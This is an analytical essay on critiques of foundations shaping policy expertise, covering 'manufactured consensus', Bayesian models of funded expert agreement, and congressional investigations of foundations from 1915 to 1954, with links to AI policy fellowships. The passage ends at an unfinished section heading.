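# Critiques of philanthropic influence over policy expertise, from the Ford Foundation to AI policy fellows

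## The charge against foundations and the terms it uses

Philanthropic foundations in the United States have tried to shape public policy for more than a century, largely by paying for research, graduate training, conferences, and specialists who advise legislators and officials. Critics object that a foundation can assemble experts who share its view and then cite them as though they had reached it independently. In the twentieth century, critics targeted the Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford foundations. In the 2020s, they have turned to AI policy, where the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) has paid for fellows in congressional offices.

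The strongest version of the charge has five steps, which are easier to follow with an invented case. Suppose the heir to a furniture fortune becomes convinced that night flights over cities damage people's hearts, and sets up the Halden Foundation to do something about it.

1. Halden pays for research. Four universities get $6 million to study aircraft noise and heart disease.
2. It trains the researchers, with scholarships for twenty doctoral students.
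3. It convenes them at a conference every spring, where they get to know one another and start to write papers together.
4. It places some of them near power. Two of the new PhDs spend a year in the offices of members of Congress who deal with aviation, where they write briefing notes and suggest witnesses for hearings.
5. It cites their agreement. When a bill to ban night flights appears, Halden's president polls the conference and writes in a newspaper that 84% of independent noise researchers support a ban.

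All of the research in this example may be good, and nobody has to lie about aircraft noise. Steps one to four are ordinary philanthropy. The problem is the word "independent" in step five. Critics use the term "manufactured consensus" for agreement among experts that exists, or looks wider than it is, because a funder paid for it, and that the funder then cites as independent.

The political scientist Inderjeet Parmar (2026) argues in *Liberal crisis machine* that foundations draw scholars into networks through research money, professional societies, conferences and journals, and that these networks then produce knowledge that journalists and policymakers take seriously. Parmar's case is the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker that set out to replace free-market economic thinking with ideas more favourable to state action. Jennifer Harris, who worked on that programme, joined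 President Biden's National Security Council and National Economic Council and returned to Hewlett in 2023. Parmar thinks this blurs the line between foundation and state. But her career would look roughly the same if the White House had simply wanted an expert on industrial policy, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Who pays whom

Halden is a private foundation. The US tax agency, the IRS, says in its guide *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation* that a typical private foundation has a single major source of money, usually one family or company, and mostly makes grants instead of running programmes. Other charities are public charities, including most universities and many research bodies. The law is stricter for private foundations. The IRS explains that they pay tax on their investment income, must distribute money every year and face strict limits on dealings with their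 insiders.

A think tank is a research organisation that writes for policymakers and lives mainly on grants, contracts and donations. Ifri (2025), itself a French think tank, says that Washington think tanks supply the federal government with analysis and new administrations with senior staff. Hammond (2026), in *Think Tanks Have Defeated Democracy*, argues that lawmakers hand much of their policy work to whichever outside group shares their philosophy because American parties are weak and congressional staff budgets are tight. In Canada, Hammond's home country, parties have real memberships and strong leaders, so they have less use for such groups.

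A policy fellow is a specialist whom an outside body pays to work for a year or two in a legislative office, an agency or a think tank. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) profiles several fellows from TechCongress, a non-profit that has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, copied the design from a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. One fellow, Victoria Houed, worked in the office of the Speaker of the House, helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, and later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service or non-profits. A funder that pays for one year may therefore influence a fellow's work well beyond that year, intentionally or not.

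Money usually reaches such people through an intermediary. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, unless a private foundation meets extra conditions, it can owe a penalty tax on grants to individuals for study or travel and on grants to most bodies other than public charities. It's simpler for Halden to give to a public charity, which then picks and pays the fellow. The charity may choose freely, or it may know very well what Halden hopes for. In either case, the congressional office sees the charity's name first.

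### What tax law allows

Both kinds of organisation get their tax exemption from section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. It bars them from taking part in political campaigns, and attempts to influence legislation cannot be a "substantial part" of their activities (text reproduced in Congressional Research Service, 2024). A public charity can lobby a little. If it chooses to have its lobbying measured by spending, the formula in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lets it use 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending for lobbying. The percentage drops as the budget grows. The limit is $250,000 for a charity that spends $2 million a year, and it never exceeds $1 million.

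Private foundations get no such allowance. Under a 1969 tax law, they owe an excise tax on any lobbying expense. But "lobbying" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. For charities, the IRS counts only attempts to influence legislation, which excludes the actions of executive agencies and courts. A charity with Halden's money could press the Federal Aviation Administration all year to restrict night flights without lobbying in this sense.

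The IRS has a separate exemption for research. A foundation may pay for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" and send the results to legislators. The analysis may take a side, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. In two examples about pesticides, a project that collects only the dangers and favours bills to ban pesticides fails this test, while a report that weighs costs and benefits, finds that the harm is greater and calls for prompt legislation passes. The IRS also exempts discussion of broad social and economic problems, as well as technical advice. That advice may include the foundation's own opinion of a proposed programme if the opinion bears directly on what the foundation was asked.

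A foundation can also fund a group that lobbies and owe no tax on the grant. *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives several examples. In one, a charity plans a $200,000 project and budgets $20,000 of it for lobbying. A foundation can give $180,000 tax-free, since the rest of the project costs that much, but if it gives the full $200,000, it owes tax on $20,000. In another, a university spends part of a research grant on sending someone to testify in Congress about a specific pesticide bill. The foundation owes nothing, because it never earmarked the money for that and had no reason to doubt the university's budget. General grants carry fewer restrictions, and a charity may later spend one on lobbying as long as the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose.

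So these rules mostly don't cover step five. The tax definition does require an "independent and objective exposition", but in the pesticide examples, whether a report qualifies depends on what it contains. Halden could fund ten researchers who all want a ban and refuse a grant to an eleventh who disagrees. If the ten each wrote a fair report, all their reports would qualify, and the law would not address the decision to refuse the eleventh.

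### How this differs from campaign money and lobbying

Far larger sums reach politics by other routes. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that keep their donors secret. Direct lobbying involves less money, but Meta still spent $26 million on it in a year and Google $16.5 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

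The charge against foundations concerns influence at an earlier stage than lobbying, when officials and their staff are still working out what is true. Campaign money affects who holds office, and lobbyists try to win over the people who hold it. Officials normally know who a lobbyist's client is and can discount what they hear. They don't discount expert advice in the same way, which is why it is valuable to them. Comparing dollar totals can therefore mislead. A few million dollars spent on the only people who understand aircraft noise might matter more than a much larger advertising campaign, or might only produce some useful papers.

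### A charge from both left and right

Parmar writes from the left, with concepts from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, and sees Hewlett as a defender of corporate power that absorbs radical demands and makes them harmless. Its 32 trustees in three sample years had between them been directors or chairs of at least 55 corporations. Hammond, who works at the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, sees a system that has cut voters out. Advocacy groups look numerous, Hammond argues, but a countable number of foundations and donors supply their core funding. In an interview, Capital Research Center's *A conversation with the Foundation for American Innovation’s Samuel Hammond* (2026), Hammond calls the result a new form of patronage. (Hammond's own employer is a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy, which at least means the critic knows the trade.)

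Older conservative complaints are more partisan. City Journal compared the Ford Foundation's $42 million in education and culture grants in 1994 with the $13 million that the conservative Olin Foundation spent in total. The gap is real, but it shows only how much each side could spend, not whether anyone changed their mind. Vice President JD Vance has gone further and called the Ford and Gates foundations "cancers on American society". Schmitt quotes the remark in *Think Tanks in an Authoritarian Moment*, which defends think tanks as part of a plural system of knowledge outside government control.

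The two camps make incompatible claims about the direction of Ford's or Hewlett's influence, but they largely agree on how that influence works. In *Philanthropy and global (dis)order*, O'Connor finds the same overlap abroad, where progressive critics of the Gates Foundation's seed programmes in Africa and nationalist critics of George Soros's foundations in Hungary start from similar principles.

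In 2026 the argument has become part of the fight over AI regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a series of attacks by Trump officials on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) makes step five of the argument in its title, by putting "independent" in quotation marks.

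### Four explanations of the same facts

Suppose a journalist obtains Halden's grant records and finds that it paid 40 researchers, who all favour the ban. At least four things could explain this.

1. Halden bought opinions. Some researchers had doubts or no view, and came round because the money depended on it.
2. Halden amplified people who already agreed. This is selective funding: nobody changed their mind, but one side got louder.
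3. Grantees censored themselves. Some found weak effects or came to dislike the ban, and kept quiet for fear of losing the next grant, although Halden never asked them to.
4. Halden backed people who were right, and they persuaded others.

The grant records look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

If Halden bought opinions, researchers' views should shift in the direction Halden likes when the money arrives, without new data to explain the change. One could test this by comparing them with similar applicants who were turned down. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research that used public records for a related test, matching gifts from companies' charitable foundations with the comments that non-profits send to federal agencies on proposed rules. A friendly comment soon after a gift could mean that the gift changed the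 group's position, or that it paid for the staff time to write down a position the group already held, so one would need to know what the group thought beforehand. Companies also have profits at stake, so a result about them may not apply to a foundation like Halden.

Selective funding changes which experts are heard without changing what any of them thinks. Suppose there are 200 noise researchers in the country and 60 of them (30%) favour a ban. Halden picks its 40 grantees from those 60. It then invites the grantees and ten other researchers to its conference, and two of the ten also favour the ban. So 42 of the 50 researchers invited favour it, which is the 84% that Halden's president cited in the newspaper. To detect this selection, one would survey all 200 researchers, read what the grantees had published before their grants, and look at who was turned down.

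Self-censorship is harder to see because the evidence is what people didn't say. The signs would be a gap between what grantees tell an anonymous survey and what they publish, completed studies that never appear, or people who turn critical once they no longer need the money. One reason to expect it, according to Education Week (2020), is that the people funders ask for feedback are often hoping for a grant from them. Nobody needs to intend this, which is why the title of Education Next's *How Education Philanthropy Can Accidentally Promote Groupthink and Bandwagonism* includes the word "accidentally". Testimony about pressure also tends to come without names. In a law journal in the early 1960s, the conservative writer Russell Kirk described institutions that enforced conformity with the preferences of foundation administrators, but he declined to identify the scholars involved because that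 would add to their difficulties. He may well have been right to protect them, but readers had no way to check his account.

If Halden's researchers are right, people with no Halden money should come to agree once they see the data, including some whom the airlines pay. Other teams should get the same results. Another test is whether Halden keeps funding a group whose study finds no harm to the heart, and whether it publishes the study. This explanation is plausible. O'Connor reports the political scientist Rob Reich's argument that foundations, which face neither elections nor markets, can take long-term risks that governments and companies avoid. A foundation that did this well would back some sound ideas early, and would later be surrounded by experts who agreed with it.

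Purchase and persuasion are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a researcher who had never thought about night flights takes a Halden grant, studies them for three years and ends up in favour of a ban. Either the money or the data may explain the conclusion. If researchers without a grant saw the same data and reached the same conclusion, that would suggest persuasion. Real cases will often be mixtures. In the same year, Halden could be correct about heart disease, fund only researchers who already agreed, and frighten one doubter into silence.

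## When agreement among funded experts counts as evidence

Suppose a member of Congress has to vote on Halden's bill and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that night flights damage people's hearts. She can't judge the studies herself, so she asks experts, each of whom is right 70% of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to use here with odds. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. An expert has a 0.7 probability of reporting harm if the harm is real and a 0.3 probability if it isn't, so one report of harm multiplies the member's odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and raises her belief to 70%. If five experts report harm and each reached that view independently, her odds become (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%.

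Now suppose Halden chose the five because they report harm. If each of the country's 200 noise researchers is right 70% of the time, about 140 will report harm if night flights are harmful, and about 60 will if they aren't. Halden can find five either way, so the member should stay at 50% after hearing them. If she doesn't know how Halden chose them, she'll go to 98.6%, even though none of the five lied or changed their mind.

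Only 60 of the 200 favour a ban. If the people who favour a ban are the ones who believe in the harm, 60 is about what we would expect if night flights were harmless. A member who could poll the whole field would then end up nearly certain that night flights are harmless, the opposite of what Halden's panel told her.

Many real panels will fall somewhere in between. If two of the five experts reached their view independently and Halden picked the other three because they agreed, only those two count as evidence, and the member should end up about 84% confident. The same holds if the three are repeating what one of the two found. Researchers who share a supervisor or a dataset also tend to make the same mistakes, whether or not a foundation funds them, so agreement among five experts is often weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones.

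Even mild suspicion greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose the member thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody picked the panel for its agreement. Five independent experts would all report harm about 17% of the time if the harm is real and 0.2% of the time if it isn't, whereas a picked panel would report it either way. She should then put the probability that the harm is real at about 71%, barely higher than if she had heard from one expert she trusted. Honest experts lose most of their persuasive force if she can't tell them apart from a picked panel.

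### Paying one side to speak

Officials know that interested parties slant their advice, so they look for agreement from people with other interests. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oil company that knows a lot about drilling but has reason to play down the environmental harm of drilling in the Arctic. The company's claims become more credible when a group with neutral or opposing interests supports them. That support is weaker evidence if the company has secretly given the group a grant.

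In theory, a grant can mislead a regulator without changing what the recipient says. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in the published version of the same work (mainly a statistical study of comments on federal rules), point to a small theoretical model of this from their working paper. In the model, the company subsidises only outside groups that already agree with it, and nobody's position changes. The regulator can't fully see the financial ties, and so misreads a group's decision to comment. This can make policy worse, though the damage is less of a concern under some conditions, and disclosure reduces it under others.

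In an invented example, twenty non-profits have studied a proposed rule on night flights, and they split ten to ten. Only two on each side can afford the staff time to write a proper comment. The funder Halden pays for the other eight supporters to write one, so the regulator receives ten comments in favour and two against, all sincere. If each group is right 70% of the time and the regulator treats the twelve as a fair sample, that split justifies more than 99% confidence in the rule, while the views of all twenty would have justified only 50%.

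Disclosure works well in this example. If each comment named its funder, the regulator could set aside the eight that Halden paid for and see that the other four were split two to two. Disclosure works less well if the regulator learns who paid but not how the funder chose whom to pay. The regulator would learn little from a grant by a foundation that pays for comments on both sides and a lot from a grant by one that turns away every opponent, but the two grants would look identical on a disclosure form.

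The funder in this model is a company that wants a particular rule and supports whoever also wants it. It has no reason to care whether they are right, and it gains from secrecy. Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked email about funding groups to argue against a ban on Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in which a Monsanto executive wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background". A foundation that publishes its grants does not keep its role secret, at least from officials who read the list.

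In a plain-language summary also called *Hall of Mirrors*, Fisman favours disclosure over a ban on such gifts, because intent would be hard to prove and a company's ability to build a broad coalition may be useful information for regulators. This seems only partly right to me, since a coalition is informative to the extent that its members could have refused.

 

### Real findings, selectively passed on

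A funder can also leave researchers alone and just choose which results reach officials. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* to understand how the tobacco industry had sustained doubts about whether smoking was harmful.

In the simulations, scientists compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment looks better so far, then revises their beliefs based on their own results and those of their neighbours. Policymakers run no trials, start out doubting the new treatment, and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results and passes on only those that make the new treatment look bad. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while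 the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

This works because small studies of a modest effect often produce misleading results. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and fifty scientists each try it on ten patients. About 13 of them will see it fail more often than it succeeds, and the propagandist can forward all of those results. If each scientist had 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand would get such a result, and the propagandist would usually have nothing to send. Weatherall and colleagues also found that policymakers were harder to fool when they listened to more scientists.

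The policymakers in this model are rational in a narrow sense. They update correctly on each result, but they never ask why it reached them, and they count it twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. A good congressional aide would do better on both counts. Unlike the propagandist, which wants policymakers to believe the worse theory, Halden wants them to believe what it thinks is true. But if it forwards only the studies that find harm, they receive a selected sample, as they do from the propagandist.

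### Changing which methods survive

So far the field has stayed honest and intact, and a diligent official could get the right answer by consulting every expert in it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how funding can remove that option.

Their case is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors believed would prevent heart attacks by suppressing the irregular beats. In the late 1970s, a group around the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown was cautious about this and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies funded the second group. Manufacturers also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference they held on how regulators should evaluate the drugs.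 Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

The quicker method gradually became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. Then a large randomised trial, reported in 1989, showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had recommended the same methods before and after he took industry money, and the companies had picked him because he already held those views.

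Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen without any corruption. Its twenty researchers differ in their methods and in how many experiments they run. Some methods make the drug look better than it is, and the company funds anyone whose method does so by more than a set margin. The money pays for extra experiments. From time to time a researcher leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of someone already there, with more productive researchers more likely to be copied.

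That last rule makes the effect compound. Researchers start with an average of about 75 experiments each per round. If five of the twenty get funding for 100 more each, their share of all experiments rises from 25% to about 44%, and so does the share of newcomers who adopt their flattering method. Those newcomers then qualify for funding too. In the simulations, even small amounts of money made the field noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment.

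Adding an independent funder can make things worse. If a public agency rewards the most productive researchers, it will reward many who were productive because the company funded them, and they will benefit from both funders. Holman and Bruner compare this with an agency that ignores company-funded experiments when it judges a researcher's record.

This is the model that best fits steps two and three of the charge, the scholarships and the conferences. It also spoils one of the tests for selective funding, the survey of all 200 noise researchers. After twenty years of Halden scholarships, that survey might find 150 who sincerely agree. (Parmar's Gramscian theory of cultural hegemony also has one set of ideas becoming common sense, but it gives the main role to class interests.)

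In the model, a company that wants its drug to look effective chooses which researchers to fund only by their methods. A foundation that sincerely thought the methods favoring the drug were better would therefore produce the same results. But money need not be the cause of a mistaken consensus. The simulated field often settled on the worse treatment even with no company and a moderate variety of methods. The real field did correct itself, through a trial in which many industry-funded researchers played leading roles, but few policy questions ever get such a decisive trial.

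*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies industrial selection and a related tactic, "industrial distraction", to technology companies. In industrial distraction, a company pays for sound research into other causes of the harm its product does. Halden could do something similar by accident if it funded so much work on aircraft noise that nobody was left to find out whether exhaust fumes were the real problem.

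### Staff as a subsidy

Policy fellows raise a different issue because they may never need to persuade anyone. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) model lobbying as a matching grant of information, political intelligence and labour to legislators the lobbyist has carefully chosen, rather than as buying votes or changing minds. The grant is "matching" because it adds to work the legislator is already doing.

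Suppose a senator already wants to restrict night flights, but has only one aide to cover aviation, pensions and farming, so the idea goes nowhere. Then a fellow whose salary is paid from outside spends a year drafting the bill, finding co-sponsors and answering objections. Neither the senator nor the fellow has changed their opinion, but Congress now has a bill on night flights, and perhaps no bill on some other problem that no foundation funded anyone to work on. A study that measured only changes in opinion would miss this influence.

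Hall and Deardorff's theory describes professional lobbyists who want to advance a policy and help legislators who already support it. Fellows fit the theory imperfectly because they take instructions from the office, which can ignore their advice or assign them other work. Halden's fellows would subsidise one side if they all went to senators who want a ban, but if they went to both supporters and opponents, they would subsidise attention to the topic. Halden may want that too, but it is much easier to defend.

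*Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019) presents a model in which lobbyists choose whom to subsidise, but policymakers short of resources also induce the subsidies. A legislator's office that expects free specialists has less reason to pay for its own.

None of this misleads anyone about the evidence, as long as the fellow only supplies labour. The earlier problem returns if the fellow also picks the witnesses for a hearing from Halden's conference, because the senators on the committee would then hear from a selected panel without knowing that anyone had selected it.

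### What the source of the money can't settle

Halden's selection leaves the member of Congress at 50%, but it doesn't take her any lower. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Night flights may well damage people's hearts even if Halden paid everyone who has ever said so.

Holman and Bruner report a version of this reply from scientists who think that discounting industry-funded work goes against the nature of science, which assesses facts apart from the personal qualities of whoever reports them. Some industry scientists add that they trained in the same universities and laboratories as everyone else, so suspicion of them is irrational. This is a good answer to the claim that a particular study is wrong because of who paid for it. But it doesn't rebut the models, which already assume that every researcher is honest and still cast doubt on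 inferences from how many experts agree.

That inference matters less when people can check the work. The worked example assumes that the member can only count experts. If Halden's researchers publish their data and an aide can rerun the analysis, or if an airline-funded team gets the same result, she has evidence that doesn't depend on how Halden chose its grantees. The same goes for an argument whose steps she can follow. But checking each study isn't enough if the studies are small. In the tobacco model every result would pass, so she also needs to know which studies are missing.

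The models also leave out a funder that selects for accuracy. Suppose half the experts in a field are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%, and a foundation can tell which is which. If it picks two of the better ones without looking at their conclusions, and they agree, the member should be about 94% confident that they are right. With two experts of average accuracy, she should be only 84% confident. So selection can make agreement more informative, and a foundation that selects well this way helps officials.

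A foundation convinced of the harm will tend to think researchers who find harm are better researchers. It could guard against this by choosing people for their record on other questions, or before they have studied this one. Outsiders can look at how much its grantees disagree. If Halden had chosen 40 researchers for accuracy alone, each right 80% of the time and working independently, the chance that all 40 would correctly report harm would be about 1 in 7,500. Even at 95% accuracy, it would be only 13%. Unanimity is normal where the shared evidence is overwhelming, as it is on smoking and lung cancer. On a question as open as Halden's, agreement among all 40 would suggest that the foundation had considered their conclusions when choosing them.

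## What congressional investigations found, 1912 to 1969

An outsider would need Halden's letters and its list of rejected applicants to find out whether it chose researchers after looking at their conclusions. Unlike scholars and journalists, Congress can demand such papers and question people under oath. It investigated foundations several times between 1912 and 1969. Byrnes (2004), in *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road*, sorts the inquiries into two groups. The investigators of 1915, 1954 and the 1960s alleged widespread abuse, including control over public policy. A House committee in 1952, the Treasury in 1965 and the Peterson Commission (a private body) in 1970 found little abuse and recommended modest regulation. The division isn't neat, because some investigators in 1915 and 1954 rejected their own inquiry's main findings.

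### Ludlow and the hiring of Mackenzie King

Congress created the Commission on Industrial Relations in August 1912 to investigate the causes of labour unrest. Frank Walsh, a Missouri lawyer, chaired the commission, whose nine members had to include at least three employers and three representatives of organised labour. In April 1914, militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners at Ludlow, Colorado. About twenty people died, eleven of them children. The Rockefeller family controlled the largest company in the strike, Colorado Fuel & Iron. Later that year, the new Rockefeller Foundation hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister and future prime minister, to study industrial relations.

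The Commission on Industrial Relations (1915) obtained the letter that had invited King to work with the Rockefellers and quoted it in its final report. According to the letter, John D. Rockefeller Jr. and a colleague wanted King's help "in their purely corporate capacity as owners and directors of large industries". A foundation was paying for research that its founders wanted for their own businesses. I don't know of better evidence from any of these inquiries, because it comes from the accused themselves.

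The commission's research director, Basil Manly, also objected that King refused to publish what he found in Colorado, which Manly took as a sign of bad faith. It may have been, but someone trying to settle a bitter dispute also has ordinary reasons to keep confidences. *W.L. Mackenzie King* (2003), a study of King's work for Rockefeller, credits him with a plan for worker representation in Colorado that became a prototype of the company union, so the foundation's scholar did work on the employer's problem.

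None of this shows that King misreported anything or that any legislator relied on his research. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, told the commission that the foundation's conclusions would not convince workers or greatly influence employers, according to the newspaper story *Gompers Assails Foundation*. If he was right, disclosure worked, because everyone knew who was paying King and could discount the results.

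The Rockefeller Foundation (1915) answered the commission's questionnaires in a 103-page document. King complained publicly about Walsh's treatment of the evidence, and the *Logan Republican* reported his complaint under the headline "King Accuses Walsh of Distorting Testimony" (1915).

Manly's wider case against foundations mixed facts with guesses. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations did hold at least $250 million between them, and their yearly income was at least twice what the federal government spent on education and social service. Most of the Rockefeller trustees were salaried employees of Rockefeller or the foundations. Manly then argued that because the foundations held shares in dominant corporations, those corporations' policies must influence their own. The suspicion is reasonable, but share ownership is evidence only of a motive, and Manly needed to show that the motive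 had changed some of the foundations' grants.

The Carnegie pensions are better evidence, because they did change what institutions did. Several colleges cut their ties to a church and rewrote their charters so that their professors could qualify for pensions from a Carnegie foundation. Manly thought it "would seem conclusive" that such colleges would change their teaching even more easily. I don't think it is, because a college whose church connection has become a formality gives up very little by dropping it, and might still fight hard over who teaches economics.

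Manly wanted to recommend abolishing large general-purpose foundations, but couldn't define them in a way that excluded other charities. He instead recommended requiring any multi-purpose body with more than $1 million to have a federal charter, which would cap its size and let the government inspect its finances, but Congress enacted none of these measures.

Walsh assured Congress that the facts in the staff report were "beyond the realm of controversy". He and the three labour members signed it, but the economist John Commons and the reformer Florence Harriman rejected all of the staff's findings because the employers, workers and others affected had not had the chance to criticise them. Commons and Harriman thought that private endowments had often started useful work which government later took over, and they wanted a full investigation before any new law. But they were stricter than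 Manly in one respect, because they wanted no alliance between foundations and government and wanted officials barred from seeking foundation money. A government office that accepted a specialist paid by a foundation would break that rule.

### The question the Cox Committee left open

In 1915 critics had feared that foundations served big business, but by 1952 they feared that foundations were undermining it. The House of Representatives set up a committee under Edward Cox, a Georgia Democrat, to investigate whether foundations were funding "un-American and subversive activities".

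The House Select Committee to Investigate Foundations acknowledged in its *Final Report of the Select Committee to Investigate Foundations and Other Organizations* (1953) how little it had been able to check. In under six months, it sent questionnaires to more than 1,500 organisations, interviewed over 200 people and heard about 40 witnesses. It noted that four royal commissions had taken eighteen years to examine England's charities. The Rockefeller Foundation alone had made almost 30,000 grants. The committee also failed to get the executive order it needed to read foundations' tax returns, so it could not establish how many foundations existed or how much they owned. It returned about $25,000 of its $75,000 budget, so lack of time seems to have limited its work more than lack of money.

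The committee concluded that the Communist Party had tried to infiltrate foundations and had mostly failed. Its most precise figures concern the Guggenheim Foundation, which gives fellowships to scholars and artists. Of more than 2,000 fellows, 40 had received unfavourable mentions from government agencies and another 41 had ten or more "citations", about 4% in total. But these figures count people whom other investigators had already named, in a period when investigators named people freely, and are not evidence of what anyone did with the fellowship.

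The committee also listed a question much closer to manufactured consensus: whether foundations, through their power to give and withhold money, had moved the "center of gravity" of colleges to a point outside the colleges themselves. The committee wrote that people in a good position to know had raised this criticism, but that it was not well enough advised to "hazard a view". Foundations later sought refuge in the Cox findings, as Byrnes puts it, but the committee had made no finding on this question.

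The committee members saw little problem with people sitting on several foundation boards at once. They reasoned that able people are in demand and that most large foundations had their offices in New York. They did want more trustees from west of the Hudson, and they recommended that foundations account publicly for their grants. Within a year, the committee's research director, Joseph Kiger, had written the Russell Sage Foundation's *Operating Principles of the Larger Foundations* (1953). A suspicious reader in 1953 might well have wondered whether the committee's findings were slanted, though this later job can't show that they were.

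### The Reece Committee and the clearing houses

One of Cox's colleagues, the Tennessee Republican Carroll Reece, thought the inquiry had avoided the hardest questions, and he obtained a second one in 1953. Reece was biased from the start. According to Time, he opened by announcing evidence of "a diabolical conspiracy back of all this". *House Committee Starts Hearing on Foundations* reported that he had also promised to "get" the Fund for the Republic, a civil liberties group that Ford had financed.

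The committee's three Republicans concluded that foundations had enormous power over American thinking, and that overlapping boards of trustees amplified it. According to Press' *Foundations in U.S* (1954), a wire report from Washington, they added that the foundations' professional administrators held the actual power. This weakens their point about overlapping boards, because if the staff made the decisions, it mattered less who sat on two boards.

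The committee's lawyer, René Wormser, later gave a more convincing account of how the influence might work. *Foundations* (Wormser, 1958) describes how the large foundations gave money to "clearing houses" such as the Social Science Research Council, which then helped select the scholars who received it. Suppose three foundations supply most of the money in a field, and all three ask the same ten scholars whom to fund. A researcher could apply to all three and be turned down each time by the same ten people. After twenty years the field would closely resemble those ten scholars even without a conspiracy, for the reasons in Holman and Bruner's model.

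The committee was well placed to test this by using the clearing houses' files to find out whether the applicants they refused got money elsewhere. Its majority acknowledged that the foundations and clearing houses had fully cooperated in supplying information. But Wormser concedes that for lack of time and money the committee could attempt only a partial investigation of "some of the less desirable features" of foundations. Cases chosen for their faults are evidence that a fault exists, but not that it is common or that foundations steered a whole discipline. The majority wrote that it had conducted "an incomplete inquiry" and that its conclusions were open to revision.

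Part of the complaint was really about taste in research. The majority thought that foundations paid for too much fact-gathering by large teams, and gave the example of a $250,000 project on the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China. Perhaps that was a waste, but a project can be wasteful without pushing anyone's politics. (Ford's behavioural science programme of the same years left archives that say much more about steering than these hearings do.)

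The committee's procedure did it even more harm. Library records of the House Special Committee to Investigate Tax-Exempt Foundations (1954) list hearings on nineteen days between 10 May and 9 July. Critics of the foundations testified first. The majority said this let the foundations know the charges before replying, which would have been fair if the foundations had then had their turn to testify. But the three Republicans outvoted the two Democrats to end public hearings and accept sworn written statements just as the foundations, according to Time, were beginning their defence. The official reason, as given in Time's *Report Card*, was to speed up the inquiry and develop the facts in "an orderly and impartial manner".

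This was plainly unfair to the foundations, and I think it also deprived their critics of the best opportunity they ever had. Members of Congress could have asked the presidents of Carnegie, Ford and Rockefeller, under oath and with follow-up questions, how they chose grantees and what happened to the people they refused. In written statements, the foundations could choose which questions to answer.

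Still, some of the written replies were good. Norman Dodd, the committee's research director, had blamed foundations for a "revolution" that had taken place in American government since the early 1930s. In a statement quoted in Time's *We Pay Our Way*, Rockefeller Foundation president Dean Rusk replied that Dodd had left out the Great Depression and two world wars. Because those events could explain the growth of government, that growth is not evidence of foundation influence.

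Rusk was less persuasive on research methods. He wrote that no foundation could or should referee the old dispute between empirical studies and general principles. But a foundation that spends most of its social science money on one side affects which side wins, whether or not it sees that as its role. The Harvard Crimson's *Private Foundations Charged With Subversion* quotes Ford's president, Rowan Gaither, denying that Ford had used any money for propaganda or to influence legislation.

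Three of the five members rejected the final report's central charge. The two Democrats, Wayne Hays and Gracie Pfost, refused to sign it. They called the procedures "barbaric" and said the committee had heard witnesses hostile to the foundations in full, then stopped when the other side began. Angier Goodwin, a Republican who had also served under Cox, signed the report but added a statement disagreeing with its main points.

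The majority's documented findings concerned tax. The Ford family avoided estate tax on most of its fortune and kept control of the Ford Motor Company by giving about 90% of its shares to the Ford Foundation as non-voting stock. The Reid Foundation held millions of dollars in notes from the publisher of the New York Herald Tribune, under a contract to help that company with its finances. The Herald Tribune was also one of three newspapers that the majority criticised for hostility to the investigation, so the majority may have chosen this example deliberately. Wormser reprints several of the proposed remedies, including opening foundations' full tax filings to the public and limiting most grant-making foundations to a life of ten to twenty-five years.

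### Patman, Ford and Robert Kennedy's aides

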